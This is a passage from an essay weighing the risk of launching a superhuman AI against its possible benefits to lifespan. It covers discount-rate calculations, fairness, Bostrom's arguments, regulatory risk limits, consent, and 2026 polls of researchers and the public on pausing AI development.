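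Poor people have less to lose from a failed launch and may have more to gain from a successful one. At a 3% discount rate, a launch that made someone's life not only longer but five times as good would raise their limit on acceptable risk from 44% to 89%. Poor people also tend to die sooner. According to Bostrom, life expectancy at birth differs by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. The gap in average *remaining* years is much smaller, because poor countries have younger populations, but it does not disappear.

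All this assumes that the benefits reach them. According to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, John Licato of the University of South Florida warns that the gains might go only to organisations that can afford the most advanced models.

Many theories of fairness give extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off, a view called prioritarianism. This extra weight usually shortens the best delay. For four of the 20-year-olds above and one of the 85-year-olds, waiting ten years gains the young people about 827 years in total and loses the old person about 624, so waiting is better if every year counts equally. If the old person's years count 1.5 times as much, the weighted loss is about 937 and launching now is better.

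The old person may not be the one who is badly off, since she has few years left but has already had 85. Bostrom rejects the idea that having lived longer weakens someone's claim. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless they get a drug that would let them live to 50, but there is only one dose. He thinks their claims are equally strong, or that the 20-year-old's may be slightly stronger. He therefore argues that it makes more sense to compare people's total lifespans. In rich countries, people now around 80 have the shortest expected lifespans, because younger people will benefit from decades of medical progress. Giving the older group priority would again favour an early launch. In poor countries, where many children die young, he finds the effect unclear.

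The "full cup" view, on which years beyond about 70 add little to a life, favours a longer delay. A 20-year-old in a rich country has 50 years to go until 70 and can expect to live about 47 of them anyway. Even if a successful launch guaranteed all 50, it would be worth a risk of at most 6%. If life also became twice as good, that limit would rise to 53%. People over 70 would gain no years that counted, so they would lose their special claim to a quick launch, and priority would shift to the young. Bostrom's reasons for rejecting the full cup view are persuasive if rejuvenation works, but weaker if the machine would add years without restoring youth.

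### Who may impose the gamble

Launching such an intelligence would lack two safeguards that ordinary risky choices have, consent and compensation. Nobody could opt out the way a patient can refuse an operation, and if the launch caused extinction, nobody would be left to compensate. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives".

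Regulators allow far smaller risks when people have not chosen them. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), suggests that a yearly risk of death is intolerable above 1 in 1,000 for workers and above 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who bear a risk for society's benefit. Over 40 years, the limit for the public adds up to about 0.4%. The 10% median in AI Impacts' latest survey is 25 times as high, and it includes the chance that everyone dies together. The Executive is stricter about large accidents and regards one that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. Aircraft designers must show that failures that would destroy the plane should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours.

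The closest precedent is the atomic bomb, because some of its designers briefly worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton told the writer Pearl Buck in 1959 that he would have stopped the work if the chance had been above roughly three in a million. Other physicists on the project said that their calculations had ruled out ignition. With today's population, a three-in-a-million chance of extinction means about 24,000 expected deaths, compared with 800 million for a 10% chance.

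Part of this difference comes from consent. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr estimated that people accept about 1,000 times as much risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, as from those that others impose on them.

Supporters of an early launch can object that safety limits for power stations and aircraft assume people can do without those machines fairly safely, whereas delaying this one would also lead to deaths among people who were never asked. About 62 million people die each year, or 0.8% of the population. If a successful launch would end nearly all these deaths at once, each year of delay would lead to about as many deaths as would be expected from a 0.8% risk of extinction. Suppose a regulator required a risk of 1 in 10,000, and safety work lowered the risk from 10% at a continuous rate of 10% a year. The wait would last 69 years, and about 4.3 billion people would die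 during it at the present rate, compared with 800 million expected deaths from launching at once.

This is a strong argument against applying the usual limits mechanically, but it depends on what the machine can do. If it could prevent only a tenth of deaths, about 430 million people it could have saved would die during the 69-year wait, fewer than the expected deaths from the launch. A slightly superhuman machine that sped up medicine without curing ageing would probably be closer to this case.

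Most people also think it is worse to kill someone than to fail to save them. Bostrom relies on a similar distinction when he separates a murderous lottery from letting technology progress. But opponents can use it against him, since a company that launches a dangerous machine risks killing people, while a government that waits fails to save people from diseases it did not cause. The distinction is weaker if the government bans a treatment that would have worked.

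Requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, as Haggstrom accepts. A fairer test might be whether the gamble is in each person's own interest. With the 3% discount rate, that test would limit the risk to about 15%, the most worth taking for people with 60 years left, and to less for anyone who strongly wants humanity to survive. Even within that limit, the young would do better to wait if safety was improving quickly. Somebody would have to weigh their interests against those of the old and sick, and it is hard to see why that should be an AI company.

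### What people say they want

More AI researchers want to slow development than to continue at the present pace. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reported in November that more than half of those in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. These results match an online poll of 103 researchers that Cybernews ran from 1 to 9 October. According to Playtech, 39.2% wanted development to slow, 25.5% wanted to keep the current pace and 15.7% wanted a temporary halt, so the "stopping" in Sandle's report was only temporary.

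With so few respondents, the combined figure of 55% would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points even if Cybernews had chosen them at random. About 44% came from Europe, 26% from Asia and 21% from North America. When asked about the greatest risk of the next ten years, 20.4% chose misaligned AI, fewer than the 37.9% who chose misuse by people or the 28.2% who chose effects on society such as concentrated power. Nearly half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run.

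A much larger University College London survey of 4,260 AI researchers in the summer of 2024, before the incidents of 2026, found a similar split. Tech Brew (2025) reports that four in ten said AI should not be developed as quickly as possible, while 29% said it should.

The public seems more worried. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a poll in which 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. Interfax's *Большинство американцев выступают за замедление развития ИИ* reports that the Associated Press and the research group NORC questioned 2,140 people for the poll in late September, and that 81% thought it very important to keep AI under human control.

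In mid-September, a Public First poll for Politico offered a clearer choice. It asked more than 2,000 people in each of six countries whether AI was already good enough and development should pause to reduce the risks, or whether it should continue for the sake of significant benefits. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* reports that between 45% and 51% chose the pause and between 31% and 40% chose to continue. In the United States, Kommersant's *Politico* gives 48% for a pause and 31% against. It also reports that 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, so some people who saw that risk did not choose a pause. Among people who voted for Trump in 2024, 44% wanted a pause and 40% did not.

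Support for a ban on superintelligence looks higher still, though the poll combined the ban with a pause, so voters could not support only one. Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely American voters about the bill from Sanders and Casar, and Common Dreams reports that 68% supported it and 25% opposed it. Among Republicans, 63% supported it. The bill's permanent ban would cover programs that can both surpass human cognition and resist attempts to shut them down, so it might not cover a slightly superhuman machine that people could reliably switch off.

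The wording clearly matters, because CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. None of these questions included both a probability of catastrophe and a number of extra years of life, so the answers can't show what risk the public would accept for a cure for ageing. They do show that AI companies lack clear public consent for their present pace. The Politico poll also covered only six countries, all rich. It left out people in poorer countries, who, on Bostrom's reasoning, have more to gain from an early launch and would face the same chance of extinction.
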